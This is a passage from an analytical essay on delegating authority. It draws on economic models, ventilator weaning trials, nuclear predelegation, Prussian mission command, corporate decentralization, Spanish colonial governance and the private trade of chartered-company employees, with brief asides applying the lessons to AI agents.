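No other rule does better than this cap when every value of θ is equally likely, but another rule can do better when needs follow a different pattern. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives an example in which the executive wants either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and the subordinate always wants 0.1 more. If she permits only those two amounts, he picks the right one each time, because it is closer to what he wants. The best cap, 0.9, still lets him spend 0.5 when she wants 0.4, so its expected loss is 0.005. An executive whose needs come in a few known sizes should therefore write a short list of permitted amounts instead of a cap.

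Jia also considers an executive who knows the average value of the right action but nothing else about its distribution. To protect against the worst possible distribution, the executive should draw the cap at random and tell the subordinate what it is, because a distribution that is bad for one cap is less bad for another. Jia acknowledges that few organizations set spending limits at random.

Subordinates usually make many decisions, so they can get around a cap on each one. A manager with a limit of £10,000 per order can spend £27,000 by placing three orders of £9,000. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* finds that when a subordinate makes two decisions, it is sometimes best to fix their total and let him divide it as he likes. A budget does roughly this, and it removes the incentive to split orders.

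### Taking patients off ventilators by protocol

Researchers have tested rules written in advance on intensive care patients who need a ventilator. Staff should take patients off the ventilator as soon as they can breathe without it, because every extra day adds to the risk of infection and other harm. Normally a doctor decides when to do this. A weaning protocol is a written procedure that lets nurses and respiratory therapists test whether a patient is ready and, if so, start taking them off the ventilator without waiting for a doctor's decision.

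Kollef, Shapiro and colleagues (1997), in *A randomized, controlled trial of protocol-directed versus physician-directed weaning from mechanical ventilation*, randomly assigned 357 patients in two American teaching hospitals to one of these two methods. Patients whose nurses and therapists followed a protocol spent a median of 35 hours on the ventilator, compared with 44 hours when doctors directed the weaning. The reduction was statistically significant by one standard test and narrowly missed significance by another. About 22% of the protocol group and 24% of the other group died in hospital, a difference that could easily be chance.

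An earlier trial left more of the decision with doctors. Ely, Baker and colleagues (1996), in *Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients capable of breathing spontaneously*, had staff screen each of 300 patients every day. In one group, patients who passed had a two-hour trial of breathing on their own, and staff told the doctor if it succeeded. In the other group, staff did only the screening. Doctors decided when to remove the ventilator in both groups. Even so, the first group spent a median of 4.5 days on the ventilator, compared with 6 in the second, and 20% of patients had complications such as having to put the tube back, compared with 41%. The median delay between passing the screening and coming off the ventilator was one day in the first group and three in the second.

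This result complicates the case for advance rules. The doctors in Ely's trial had been slow to act when patients were ready, and a routine test followed by a message removed much of the delay without giving anyone else the right to decide. Part of the benefit that Kollef and colleagues found may also have come from checking each patient on a schedule.

*The usefulness of weaning protocols*, a Cochrane review by Blackwood and colleagues, combined evidence up to early 2014 from 17 trials with 2,434 patients. On average, protocols cut total time on the ventilator by 26% (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%) and did no additional harm, but neurosurgical patients did not benefit. Results varied widely between trials, and neither the type of unit nor the type of protocol explained most of the variation.

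A protocol for taking patients off ventilators also brought no clear gain in a well-staffed unit at Johns Hopkins, an American teaching hospital. In *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004) assigned 299 patients to be treated with or without the protocol, depending on whether their hospital number was odd or even. The median time on the ventilator was 60 hours with the protocol and 68 hours without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff followed the protocol fairly closely, doing the daily screening on 86% of the days it was due.

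Krishnan and colleagues suspected that their doctors had enough time to notice when patients were ready to come off the ventilator. Their unit had about 9.5 hours of doctors' time per bed per day, compared with 3.5 in Ely's trial and 4.0 in Kollef's. Doctors also filled in a printed template on every patient each day, which may have prompted them to think about the ventilator. If this explanation is right, the protocols in those trials mainly made up for overloaded doctors, and an executive with time to consider each case properly would gain little from a rule.

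The same trial shows how a single remaining approval can cause delays. After a patient passed the breathing test, nurses still needed a doctor's order to remove the ventilator. They were often reluctant to interrupt morning rounds to ask for one, and doctors who were interrupted tended to postpone the decision. The final breathing test lasted a median of 3.0 hours under the protocol, compared with 1.6 hours when doctors ordered it themselves.

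Newer reviews broadly agree with the older evidence but do not make it much stronger. *Nurse-led weaning protocols* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that protocols run by nurses reduced time on the ventilator by an average of 1.78 days, but it included only six studies, and the three randomised trials among them had a high risk of bias. *Ventilation‐Weaning Protocols in Children Admitted to Pediatric Intensive Care Units* found that some protocols helped and others did not. One of the unsuccessful protocols required staff to turn the ventilator down to minimal settings before checking whether the child was ready to come off it, which probably lengthened the process.

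### Nuclear orders given in advance

In the 1950s, American planners feared that a Soviet attack on Washington would kill the president before he could order a response. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) shows that President Dwight Eisenhower dealt with this by authorizing the use of nuclear weapons in advance. In 1956 he authorized air defence forces to use them against bombers, and in May 1957 he approved broader guidelines. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the commanders of American forces in the Atlantic and in Europe, and for the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers. The instructions allowed them to use nuclear weapons if there was no time for the president, or whoever was acting for him, to decide.

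He gave them more freedom where he thought a mistake would do less damage. Documents that the National Security Archive obtained later set out the main differences:

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | What a commander could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | None | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
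| Soviet attack on American forces abroad | Make every effort to reach him | If that failed, use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Make every effort to reach him | If that failed, the head of Strategic Air Command was to order an attack on Soviet territory |

A commander did not have to keep trying to reach the president if doing so would endanger his own forces. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required him to identify every possible means of communication in advance. He could assume that an attack on the United States had taken place only after establishing that communication was impossible. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises an early draft of the authorisation, which ruled out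 nuclear weapons against minor attacks and required commanders to report any use to the president immediately. Eisenhower also did not want commanders to delegate this power to subordinates without his specific approval.

*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) explains why such orders are hard to write. Political leaders want nuclear weapons that always work when their use is properly ordered and never work otherwise. A lock that needs a code from the president helps prevent unauthorised use but could also make the weapons useless once the president is dead. Leaders also want tight civilian control, which can make both of the other aims harder to achieve.

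Advance orders make it more likely that the weapons will work when needed. They also cost little compared with a communications network that could survive any attack, and the president can take back control if communications return. Feaver and Geers argue that relying on the line of succession would be worse, because a nuclear attack might kill many of the officials in it and few of the survivors would know the war plans.

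The drawback is that a commander who may have to act alone must have everything he needs to give a launch order, so he could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him. Only his integrity prevents this. General Curtis LeMay, who then led Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Eisenhower later insisted that a commander must know that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had actually happened. In the spending model's terms, LeMay's *b* was large, and the president could not physically enforce the cap.

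Britain uses advance orders for a narrower case. *United Kingdom* (Gower, 2019), by a former submarine commander who later worked on nuclear policy, describes how each new prime minister writes a letter to the captains of the submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. The letter gives final instructions in case an attack destroys both the political leadership and the means of sending an order. A captain may open it only after a long series of checks. The missiles have no physical or electronic locks that need an outside code, so Britain, too, depends on the integrity of its crews.

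Only the serving prime minister knows what the letters contain. This helps to deter enemies, who can never rule out retaliation, but it also means nobody else can check the wording for ambiguity. Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that, after Andy Burnham became prime minister in 2026, the Ministry of Defence told a journalist it held no record even of the options prime ministers choose from. Gower explains that officials from the Cabinet Office, a different department, brief the prime minister on those options.

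### Situations nobody foresaw

The usual objection to deciding in advance is that a situation will arise that the rule's author never imagined. In the spending model, the cap of 0.8 was safe because the executive knew that no repair should cost more than 1. If something unexpected happens and the right amount is 1.5, the subordinate underspends by 0.7 and the executive's loss is 0.49. With full freedom, he would have overspent by 0.2, and her loss would have been 0.04.

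The nuclear instructions had this weakness. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Feaver and Geers also describe a plan for cases in which the president was dead or missing. In certain circumstances, it called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, so the United States might have destroyed a country that had not attacked it. In October 1968, President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing the plan so that the response could be directed at only one of the two countries, and so that a conventional attack would be answered only with non-nuclear weapons.

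One remedy is an expiry date, which forces somebody to reconsider the rule. Eisenhower's instructions apparently had no effective one. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an aide to the new president, John F. Kennedy, warned him about the danger of such "decisions-in-advance". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they remained in force during the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. In Britain, by contrast, every new prime minister has to write new letters. But if a rule expires while the executive is absent, the subordinate has no valid instruction. It may be safer to set a review date and keep the old rule in force until the executive completes the review.

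Hospital trusts review their schedules regularly, though some much more often than others. ESNEFT's *Board Report Summary Sheet* (2026) describes an annual review that mainly added the requirements of a 2023 procurement law. HDFT's *Scheme of Reservation and Delegation* (2026) gives March 2029 as its next review date. A review can also leave a disputed rule largely unchanged. McNamara had come to think that advance nuclear orders were against American interests, but in March 1964 he recommended that Johnson approve updated instructions that were "basically the same" as Eisenhower's, presumably because he had found no better way to handle the loss of Washington.

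A more promising remedy is a clause that sends unusual cases upward, because its author does not have to predict what they will be. The British finance ministry uses one to control other departments' spending. Each department may spend up to set limits without asking, but the Office for Value for Money's *Reforming the spending control and accountability framework* gives the limit for "novel, contentious and repercussive" spending as £0. Repercussive spending could create costs or set a precedent elsewhere in government. The ministry can therefore still see unusual cases if the ordinary limits rise, as the government planned for most departments in 2026–27.

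Such a clause works only if the subordinate recognises that a case is unusual. HM Treasury's *Novel, Contentious or Repercussive Spending* (2026) gave officials new guidance on interpreting those words, which suggests they are not easy to apply. McNamara's commander would not have asked for help, because he would have believed he was facing the attack his orders described. The subordinate must also be willing to ask. The nurses at Johns Hopkins hesitated to interrupt a ward round, and ships' officers have sometimes failed to call the captain despite standing orders to do so.

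Finally, there may be nobody to ask, as in the Northern Irish incinerator case. A clause of this kind, like a written scope for an AI agent, therefore needs a default for when nobody answers. The right default depends on whether delay or a mistaken action would do more harm, and on whether anyone could undo the mistake. Under the Johns Hopkins protocol, a patient who struggled during the breathing test went back on the ventilator and rested until the next morning, so staff could safely begin the test without a doctor's order. A commander who wrongly concluded that Washington had been destroyed could recall his bombers if he learned the truth before they reached their targets, but not afterwards.

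## Giving the aim and trusting the subordinate

An executive who cannot foresee a situation can still say what she wants to achieve. She states the purpose and the limits, chooses a subordinate who will serve that purpose, and leaves the method to him. Detailed instructions are of little use once the facts differ from what she expected, but he can still work from the purpose. He also knows the most about his own situation, and much of that would be hard to put into a message even if she had time to read it.

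In the spending model, the executive is trying to reduce *b*, the measure of how far she and her subordinate disagree, rather than limit the damage their disagreement does. If *b* falls to zero, she no longer needs a cap, and he spends the right amount even on a repair that nobody foresaw. But she can seldom measure *b*.

### Mission command in the Prussian army

Armies call this approach mission command, a loose translation of the German *Auftragstaktik*. Historians often trace it to 1806, when Napoleon defeated the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt and reformers began to rebuild an army that had relied on rigid obedience. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, later commanded forces too large and spread out for one man to watch. In 1866 he directed the opening of the war against Austria from Berlin by telegraph.

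*How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik* (Vandergriff, 2018) quotes the instructions Moltke issued to senior commanders in 1869. A commander should order no more than is absolutely necessary and should not plan beyond the situation he can foresee. The higher his rank, the shorter and more general his orders should be. Each level below adds whatever precision it needs, and the details of execution come last, by word of mouth.

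A mission order contains the aim, the reason for it, the forces available, and whatever the unit must do to fit in with its neighbours, but leaves out the method. Suppose a commander tells an officer to hold a bridge until six o'clock, and a flood destroys it at noon. The officer now has no useful instruction. If the order had been to keep a crossing open until six so that the supply column could get over, he would know to look for a ford.

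German doctrine let an officer choose his methods freely, and even depart from his orders when the situation had changed fundamentally. Under the army's 1933 field manual, *Truppenführung*, an officer who changed his mission or did not carry it out had to report this, and he alone was responsible for the consequences. He also had to act within the plan of the whole force, so a local opportunity did not by itself justify departing from orders. But failing to act was a worse fault than choosing the wrong means, which discouraged officers from waiting for permission.

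The doctrine gave a subordinate little protection if his superiors disagreed with his decision. In December 1941, Soviet landings in Crimea threatened to cut off a German division, and General Hans von Sponeck withdrew it against orders. A court martial sentenced him to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to imprisonment, but Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had Sponeck shot in 1944. Few officers will use their judgement if they expect to be punished like this.

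### The training behind a short order

A short order works only if the subordinate fills in the gaps in a way his commander would accept. Prussian staff officers studied at the same academy, worked through the same kinds of map problems, and alternated between the general staff and ordinary regiments, so commanders and staff often knew how a distant colleague was likely to reason. The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* argues that officer education and command culture must develop together. Its estimate that the US Army is about a hundred years behind in adopting this culture is polemical.

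All this takes time. A company can explain its aims to a new plant manager, talk through past decisions with him and start him on small matters, but these don't replace ten years of shared exercises, so for a while it will be trusting someone it hardly knows.

### Armies that adopt the words and keep control

Martin van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985), a history of how commanders have directed armies, describes two ways to deal with uncertainty. A commander can collect and process more information, or organize his forces so that each part needs less of it. Van Creveld favours the second, and recommends letting people decide at the lowest practical level and giving them self-contained units so that they do not have to ask others for what they need.

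His chapter on Vietnam describes the opposite. An American company commander on the ground might have his battalion commander circling above him in a helicopter, with the brigade commander higher up and the division commander higher still. Each could see part of the battle and talk to the people below by radio. The company commander still knew the most about the fighting, but several superiors could interrupt him.

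The American and British armies added mission command to their doctrine in the 1980s. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) compares them with the Israeli army, which had used a similar approach since its early years. He finds a gap between doctrine and practice in all three and attributes much of it to military culture. Officers who expect one mistake to end their careers ask for instructions, and senior commanders who can watch an operation live find it hard not to intervene. Israeli commanders drew criticism after the 2006 war in Lebanon for directing the fighting from screens at headquarters. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, in an Australian army journal, likewise argues that armies adapt a foreign idea to their own habits and end up with a hybrid at best.

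An organization's statement that it trusts its subordinates is therefore weak evidence that it does. How it treated the last person whose reasonable decision turned out badly is more informative.

### Why cheaper communication moves decisions up

The helicopters and screens fit a wider pattern. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014), in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, distinguish two kinds of technology that people usually lump together. Information technology makes it easier for a subordinate to find out what he needs to know, while communication technology makes it easier for him to ask someone else.

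In their model, problems come in many types, some common and some rare. The subordinate learns to solve the commonest types himself and passes the rest up. Let *z* be the share of types he has learned, and *f*(*z*) the frequency of the next one. Learning another type costs *a*, and each question he asks costs *c* in the executive's time. He should keep learning until the cost of learning the next type equals the cost of the questions it would save:

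*a* = *c*·*f*(*z*).

Suppose *f*(*z*) = 2(1 − *z*), so that the rarest types hardly ever come up. Then *z* = 1 − *a*/(2*c*), and the share of all problems he settles himself is 1 − (1 − *z*)². The costs in this table are invented.

| Situation | *a* | *c* | Types he learns | Problems he settles himself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60% | 84% |
| Learning costs half as much | 0.2 | 0.5 | 80% | 96% |
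| Asking costs half as much | 0.4 | 0.25 | 20% | 36% |

The subordinate makes more decisions when training him becomes cheaper, and fewer when asking the executive takes less of her time, because it is then no longer worth training him to handle so much. In the last row, the executive deals with 64% of problems, up from 16%. Each takes half as much of her time, but she spends twice as much time on them in total. The firm still benefits overall because it saves on training. Her workload could fall with other numbers, but the example shows how better communication with her subordinates can leave an executive more overloaded.

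Bloom and colleagues tested the idea on manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with enterprise resource planning software, which gives them easy access to the company's data. Production workers had more autonomy where they used computer-assisted design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with data networks that made communication easier.

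Most of this evidence is correlational, and a firm that already trusts its managers may be more willing to buy them good software. To deal with this, the economists used differences that firms did not choose. Firms closer to the birthplace of SAP, the leading supplier of this planning software, were more likely to have it, and national regulation made networks more expensive in some countries than others. These comparisons strengthened the original results. An executive who wants her subordinates to decide for themselves should therefore give them better data before she gives them a faster way to reach her.

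### Trust and distance in firms

A subordinate who knows how to solve a problem may still solve it in his own interest. *The Organization of Firms Across Countries* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012) adds this to the same kind of model by assuming that a plant manager handles only some of his tasks as the chief executive would want. The larger she believes that share is, the more decisions she leaves to him. She then answers fewer questions from each plant, so she can run more plants.

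To test this, their team interviewed plant managers at almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in 12 countries in the summer of 2006. They asked how much a manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. Interviewers scored control over hiring, products and sales from 1 to 5, and tried to look past formal rules. A manager scored 4 if headquarters had to sign off but had never refused, and 3 if it approved about 80% of requests. This comes close to measuring real authority, though a lack of refusals can mislead, as Aghion and Tirole warned.

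The economists measured trust separately, as the share of people in the headquarters' region who told a public survey that most people can be trusted. Firms headquartered in regions with 12 percentage points more trust had plants with 0.15 of a standard deviation more autonomy. The difference fell to 0.07 after they allowed for country, industry, firm size and other differences. The link is real but small, and most of the variation in autonomy was between firms in the same country and industry.

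Distance seems to matter too. The estimated effect of trust was 0.958 and statistically significant when the chief executive worked at a different site from the plant, but 0.288 and not statistically significant when she worked at the same site. Bloom and colleagues expected a smaller effect at the same site, since an executive who can walk over to the plant has less need to rely on trust. But both estimates are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

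A comparison of 422 foreign-owned plants gives better evidence that trust leads companies to grant more autonomy. Economists used surveys of how much people in one country trusted people from another. A French company, for example, would typically give more autonomy to a plant in Belgium than to one in Britain, because French people trusted Belgians more than they trusted Britons. The pattern remained after the economists controlled for fixed characteristics of the home and host countries.

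These results explain when executives delegate decisions, but not whether the subordinates deserved that trust. The survey also measured trust among the general public, which may differ from one boss's trust in one manager.

### Decentralized firms in the 2008–09 crisis

Managers have long disagreed about whether delegation works in an emergency. When the chemical company DuPont ran into trouble in the depression of 1920–21, one senior manager wanted to appoint a "dictator" with full authority to meet the crisis, while another wanted to give more power to the heads of the product divisions. DuPont adopted the second plan in September 1921, after months of argument and heavy losses.

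*Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in the 2008–09 financial crisis. It used data on 1,330 firms in ten countries from the interview survey and about 8,800 American plants from a census survey. Both surveys recorded how much authority plant managers had before the crisis, so the crisis could not have caused the differences in authority.

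| Firms in the interview survey | Yearly change in sales where exports fell |
|---|---|
| More decentralized before the crisis | −8.2% |
| More centralized before the crisis | −11.8% |

The gap of 3.6 percentage points was statistically significant, and the American plants had a gap of 3.5 points. In industries where exports did not fall, decentralized and centralized firms in the interview survey did about equally well. The gap was also absent before the crisis and disappeared after roughly five years.

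Firms were not randomly assigned to be decentralized, so some other strength could explain why the decentralized ones coped better. Aghion and colleagues checked many other explanations, including workforce skills, and also compared plants within the same company, and the advantage remained. It was largest in industries where firms added and dropped products fastest, which suggests that managers' local knowledge was most useful when markets were changing quickly. The economists do not claim that decentralization is best in general, and they expect it to do worse in many other conditions.

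Their model also explains why a crisis could favour either approach. Headquarters can correct a plant manager who chooses what suits him over what is profitable, but only if it can tell from the results what he has done. The gain from central control is

*P*·(1 − α)·*k* − *C*,

where *P* is the chance that headquarters can tell, α is now the chance that the manager's favourite choice is also the profitable one, *k* is the loss when it isn't, and *C* is the cost of monitoring. Take α = 0.7, *k* = 100 and *C* = 10. In calm conditions, with *P* at 0.8, central control gains 14. In turbulent conditions, with *P* at 0.2, it loses 4. But a crisis can also set managers against headquarters, for instance over closing their own plants. If *k* doubles to 200, central control is worth having again, with a gain of 2. In the crisis of 2008–09, the turbulence seems to have mattered more.

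### Iranian units cut off from their leaders

The 2026 war in Iran is a recent case of armed forces acting on general guidance after losing contact with their leaders, though the evidence is harder to interpret than it first appears. American and Israeli strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on February 28. The Revolutionary Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles, had answered only to him.

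The next day, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, and The Jerusalem Post reported one injury. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the attack "was not our choice". According to NDTV and Iran International's *Iran military units acting independently, Foreign Minister says* (2026), he said military units were now independent and "somehow isolated", acting on general instructions given in advance.

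On March 7, President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries and said Iran's forces should stop attacking them unless those countries attacked first. Missiles and drones kept flying towards the Gulf states that day. Gambrell, Mednick and Magdy wrote in *Iran sends conflicting signals on war* (2026) that the Guard appeared to be picking its own targets.

Iran's leaders disagreed among themselves, so the units that appear to have escaped their control may have been serving an aim that some leaders still held. Pezeshkian shared power with two others on a leadership council, and one of them, the head of the judiciary, said that intense attacks would continue. The speaker of parliament said that Iran's defence policies followed Khamenei's guidance. Araghchi also had a diplomatic reason to disown an attack on Oman, whether or not anyone in Tehran had approved it.

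Iranian state media present the arrangement as deliberate. Press TV's *Architecture of endurance* (2026) lists decentralized command among the features of Iran's military doctrine. That is the government's account, but the attacks show that the armed forces could keep fighting after losing their supreme leader. It was apparently harder to change their aim than to keep them fighting. Later in the year, the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, made six military appointments in 48 hours. In *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, Sharifi interprets these appointments as an effort to close the gaps in command.

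### When a trusted subordinate drifts

An executive who trusts her subordinate checks him less, so she may be slow to notice if he stops serving her aim. He chooses the method, judges whether the situation has changed enough to justify departing from his orders, and then reports on his own work. He can stop serving her aim without any dishonesty. A plant manager who talks to customers every day may gradually come to care more about their delivery dates than about the firm's profits, while still believing he is doing what headquarters wants. Governors and traders posted overseas could drift from the aims they were given for even longer, since a letter home could take months.

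Success can also hide the problem. In August 1870, a Prussian division attacked French troops on the heights at Spicheren without orders, because its commander wrongly thought they were retreating. Nearby Prussian units, also acting on their own initiative, marched towards the sound of the guns and helped to win the battle. But the fighting caused heavy losses and upset Moltke's plan for a larger battle, which an executive who looked only at the victory would have missed.

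The model of the 2008–09 crisis makes this worry more serious. In that model, turbulence favours decentralization because headquarters can no longer tell from the results what the manager did. Headquarters then can't tell whether his aims have drifted either. So the same turbulence that strengthens the case for trusting him also makes it harder to check whether he deserves that trust.

Mission command does worst on the second of the three tests of real authority, whether the commander learns accurately and in time what was done. It does better on the first, because her aim can shape a decision she never hears about if the subordinate shares that aim. This is plausible for an officer she helped to train and much less certain for an AI agent. Mission command may also pass the third test, since she can restate the aim or replace the subordinate, but she can do so only once she knows that something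 has gone wrong.

Van Creveld suggests giving the executive a source of information that does not depend on the subordinate, which he calls a "directed telescope". Napoleon sent trusted officers to look at a particular unit or stretch of country and report directly to him. Such visits supplement regular reports, and because the executive chooses where to look, the subordinate cannot decide what she sees.

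She may start giving orders about whatever she sees through the telescope, as the commanders in the helicopters did. Her subordinate then learns to wait for instructions instead of taking the initiative she was relying on. She can reduce this risk by waiting until afterwards to discuss most of what she sees, and stepping in at once only when the harm would be serious and hard to undo.

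## Letting subordinates act first and answer later

When a letter takes months to arrive, an executive cannot approve or forbid anything in time. But she can find out later what her subordinate did, reward or punish him, and accept or reject the commitments he made in her name. If he expects this, he will consider her likely reaction before he acts.

This has some advantages over asking permission. The subordinate loses no time, and the executive judges his decision when she can see how it turned out. She also doesn't have to check every decision, because if he doesn't know which ones she will check, he has reason to be careful with all of them. Auditors rely partly on this when they review a Pakistani government office's purchases after it has spent the money. Unlike mission command, the arrangement can work even if the subordinate doesn't share the executive's aims, as long as he cares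 what happens to him afterwards.

### "I obey but do not comply"

The kings of Spain governed their American and Philippine territories through the Council of the Indies in Spain. Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, the Spanish translation of a 1960 essay, estimates that an exchange of letters took one to two years. The Council knew little about local conditions and often sent the same order to every part of the empire, so many of its orders were impractical for the officials who received them.

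A Spanish viceroy, the king's governor, could respond to an order with the formula "I obey but do not comply". He recognised the king's right to give the order but postponed carrying it out, on the theory, taken from Roman law, that a king would never knowingly command an injustice and so must have lacked some information. Spanish law allowed senior officials to postpone an order that might cause injustice or serious social conflict, but they had to justify the delay to the Council immediately.

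The Council could then repeat the order or change it. If it repeated the order, the viceroy could use the formula again and hope everyone would eventually forget the matter. An official who misjudged the Council's patience risked a reprimand, demotion or prison. Phelan finds that the new instructions usually reflected local officials' views to some extent, so these officials shared real authority while formal authority stayed in Spain.

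Indigenous workers in colonial Mexico suffered when officials put off carrying out orders from Spain. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the Indigenous population, but the colonists wanted as much food and labour as before and obtained some of it through forced work. In 1601 and 1609, orders arrived from Spain to reduce these burdens drastically. The viceroys and high court judges believed the cities would starve, so they formally accepted the orders but did not carry them out.

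The formula gave officials limited freedom. It only let a viceroy leave things as they were, and he had to tell the Council he was doing so. If he was wrong, the Council could repeat the order, though it lost another year or two. If he had started a war, the Council could not have reversed the damage so easily.

### Inquiries into officials

Everyone the king appointed, except the clergy, also had to answer for their whole term in a *residencia*, a public inquiry held when they left office. A specially appointed judge considered every charge of illegal conduct, heard the official's defence and passed sentence. The Council then reviewed the result. Penalties for serious misconduct included heavy fines, confiscation of property and prison.

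If the Council could not wait until the end of a term, it could order a *visita*, a secret investigation. The investigator could question anyone, including the viceroy, and it was debatable which of the two was in charge during the investigation.

The Council could check a viceroy's account of himself against other reports. Judges, treasury officials and bishops wrote to Spain directly, and the crown gave them overlapping responsibilities so that they would watch each other. Wealthy and educated colonists sent complaints too. Through these letters the Council had something like Van Creveld's directed telescope and didn't need to send anyone from Spain.

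It is less clear how well the inquiries worked. The Marquess of Montesclaros, viceroy of Peru from 1607 to 1615, compared them to gusts of wind in the street, which stir up dust and rubbish and make everyone cover their heads. The Council often changed the judges' sentences, which suggests to Phelan that some judges were biased or some officials had influential friends at court. He still believes the inquiries kept officials attentive to what their superiors really wanted, but he offers this as a hypothesis and presents little new data.

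Spain's laws also contradicted each other so often that no official could follow all of them. Phelan considers this useful, because it gave officials some choice and let the Council decide later which laws to enforce. But it also meant that an investigator could nearly always find a violation, so an official's safety depended partly on guessing which violations the Council would care about.

### Pay and punishment at the Hudson's Bay Company

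The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, ran its fur-trading posts in northern Canada from London. According to the South Peace Historical Society, employees who suggested a change might wait two years or more for an answer. The directors worried most about private trade, in which employees dealt in furs for their own profit.

Ann Carlos and Stephen Nicholas argued in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies* (1990) that the company understood the problem of controlling managers with such slow communication, and limited it through employment contracts, control systems and a suitable social structure at the posts. Each post had to send its account books to London every year, for example. In *Managing the Manager* (1993), they fitted a numerical model to the company's records and concluded that it did have its managers under control, which many historians had assumed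 was impossible.

Good pay was part of the method. A University of Oxford case study reports that the company gave the heads of its posts generous yearly rewards, which discouraged private trade. Broyles (1998), in *The Master's Measure*, calculated what three ship captains earned between 1726 and 1736. Each received £72 a year in wages, although most captains were at sea for only about five months. They usually also received a bonus averaging £60. The total, about £132, matched the incomes of the best-paid clergymen, lawyers and military officers. When one of the three, William Coats, lost his ship, the company withheld his bonus and later paid him only £20, even though it had cleared him of blame.

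A little arithmetic shows why a well-paid job helps when detection is unlikely. Let *g* be a captain's profit from private trade on one voyage, *p* the chance that the company finds out, *L* the future income he would lose if it dismissed him, and *F* any fine or forfeited bond. Private trade is not worth the risk if

*g* < *p*·(*L* + *F*).

Suppose the job pays £70 a year more than he could earn elsewhere and he expects to keep it for ten more years. Ignoring interest, *L* is £700. Even if the company catches only one private trader in ten, he should turn down any private profit below £70. But on his last voyage he has no job to lose, so *L* is zero and the company needs some other penalty, such as a bond. A £500 bond would deter him from private profits of up to £50. The *residencia* dealt with the same problem, since it took place when an official no longer had a post to lose.

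The chance of detection still matters, and the company seems to have caught people inconsistently. It dismissed Coats for illicit trade in 1751, after he had commanded its ships for more than twenty years. In 1744, a passenger on George Spurrell's ship watched Inuit come alongside and trade furs and whalebone for whatever those on board offered. Spurrell told him that the company forbade captains to send a boat ashore there, and none had gone. Spurrell joined the company's governing committee in 1756, and Broyles notes that his superiors apparently never suspected him of private trade.

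Private trade was also hard to distinguish from what the company tolerated. *Covenant Servants*, a history of the company's employment contracts, describes employees trapping or trading on the side and splitting the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. Unger's *Employee Opportunism in Two Early Modern British Trading Companies* compares the company with the East India Company and rejects the view that either one's management methods kept employees' opportunism under control. The dispute is hard to settle because people who traded privately and got away with it left few records.

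### Private trade by East India Company captains

The English East India Company had a harder task because its ships and trading stations were often six to eight months from London, and years could pass before it punished anyone. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, report that 15% to 20% of its men died each sailing season. At that rate, if a penalty took two seasons to arrive, 28% to 36% of the men would die before receiving it.

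The company had little hold over its captains even when they survived. It leased its ships, and until the 1780s the ships' owners could sell the post of captain. It did require oaths, and bonds of £500 or £1,000. Edward Barlow, a first mate who later became a captain and a private trader, wrote "let their own consciences be the judge" of how people had kept the oath. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that misconduct was sometimes punished, but the penalties were too weak or uncertain to stop it.

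By 1680 the company had given up trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals. Captains were supposed to collect their cargo and sail home, but many stayed and used the company's ships to trade between Asian ports. Erikson and Bearman tried to identify these captains from the records of 4,572 voyages made between 1601 and 1833. Captains didn't admit to this trading in their logs, so Erikson and Bearman looked for ships that stayed in the East longer than average for their season and also returned to a port they had already visited, after calling at more than one other port.

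Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 fitted this description. To check the measure, the two sociologists compared it with the captains' experience, because a private trader needed to know local customs and officials. The pattern appeared on 66% of voyages whose captains already knew at least four of the trading regions involved, but on only 26% of those whose captains knew none. The measure could still include some innocent captains delayed by bad weather or other causes.

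The company had to pay the ships' owners for the delays these detours caused, and these payments may have taken up to 36% of the profits in some seasons. But the captains also connected markets that had little contact with each other. When Erikson and Bearman removed the suspected private voyages from their map of the company's trade in 1712, 1720 and 1728, the map split into two unconnected parts. Removing an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations broke it up less. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to discover new ports.

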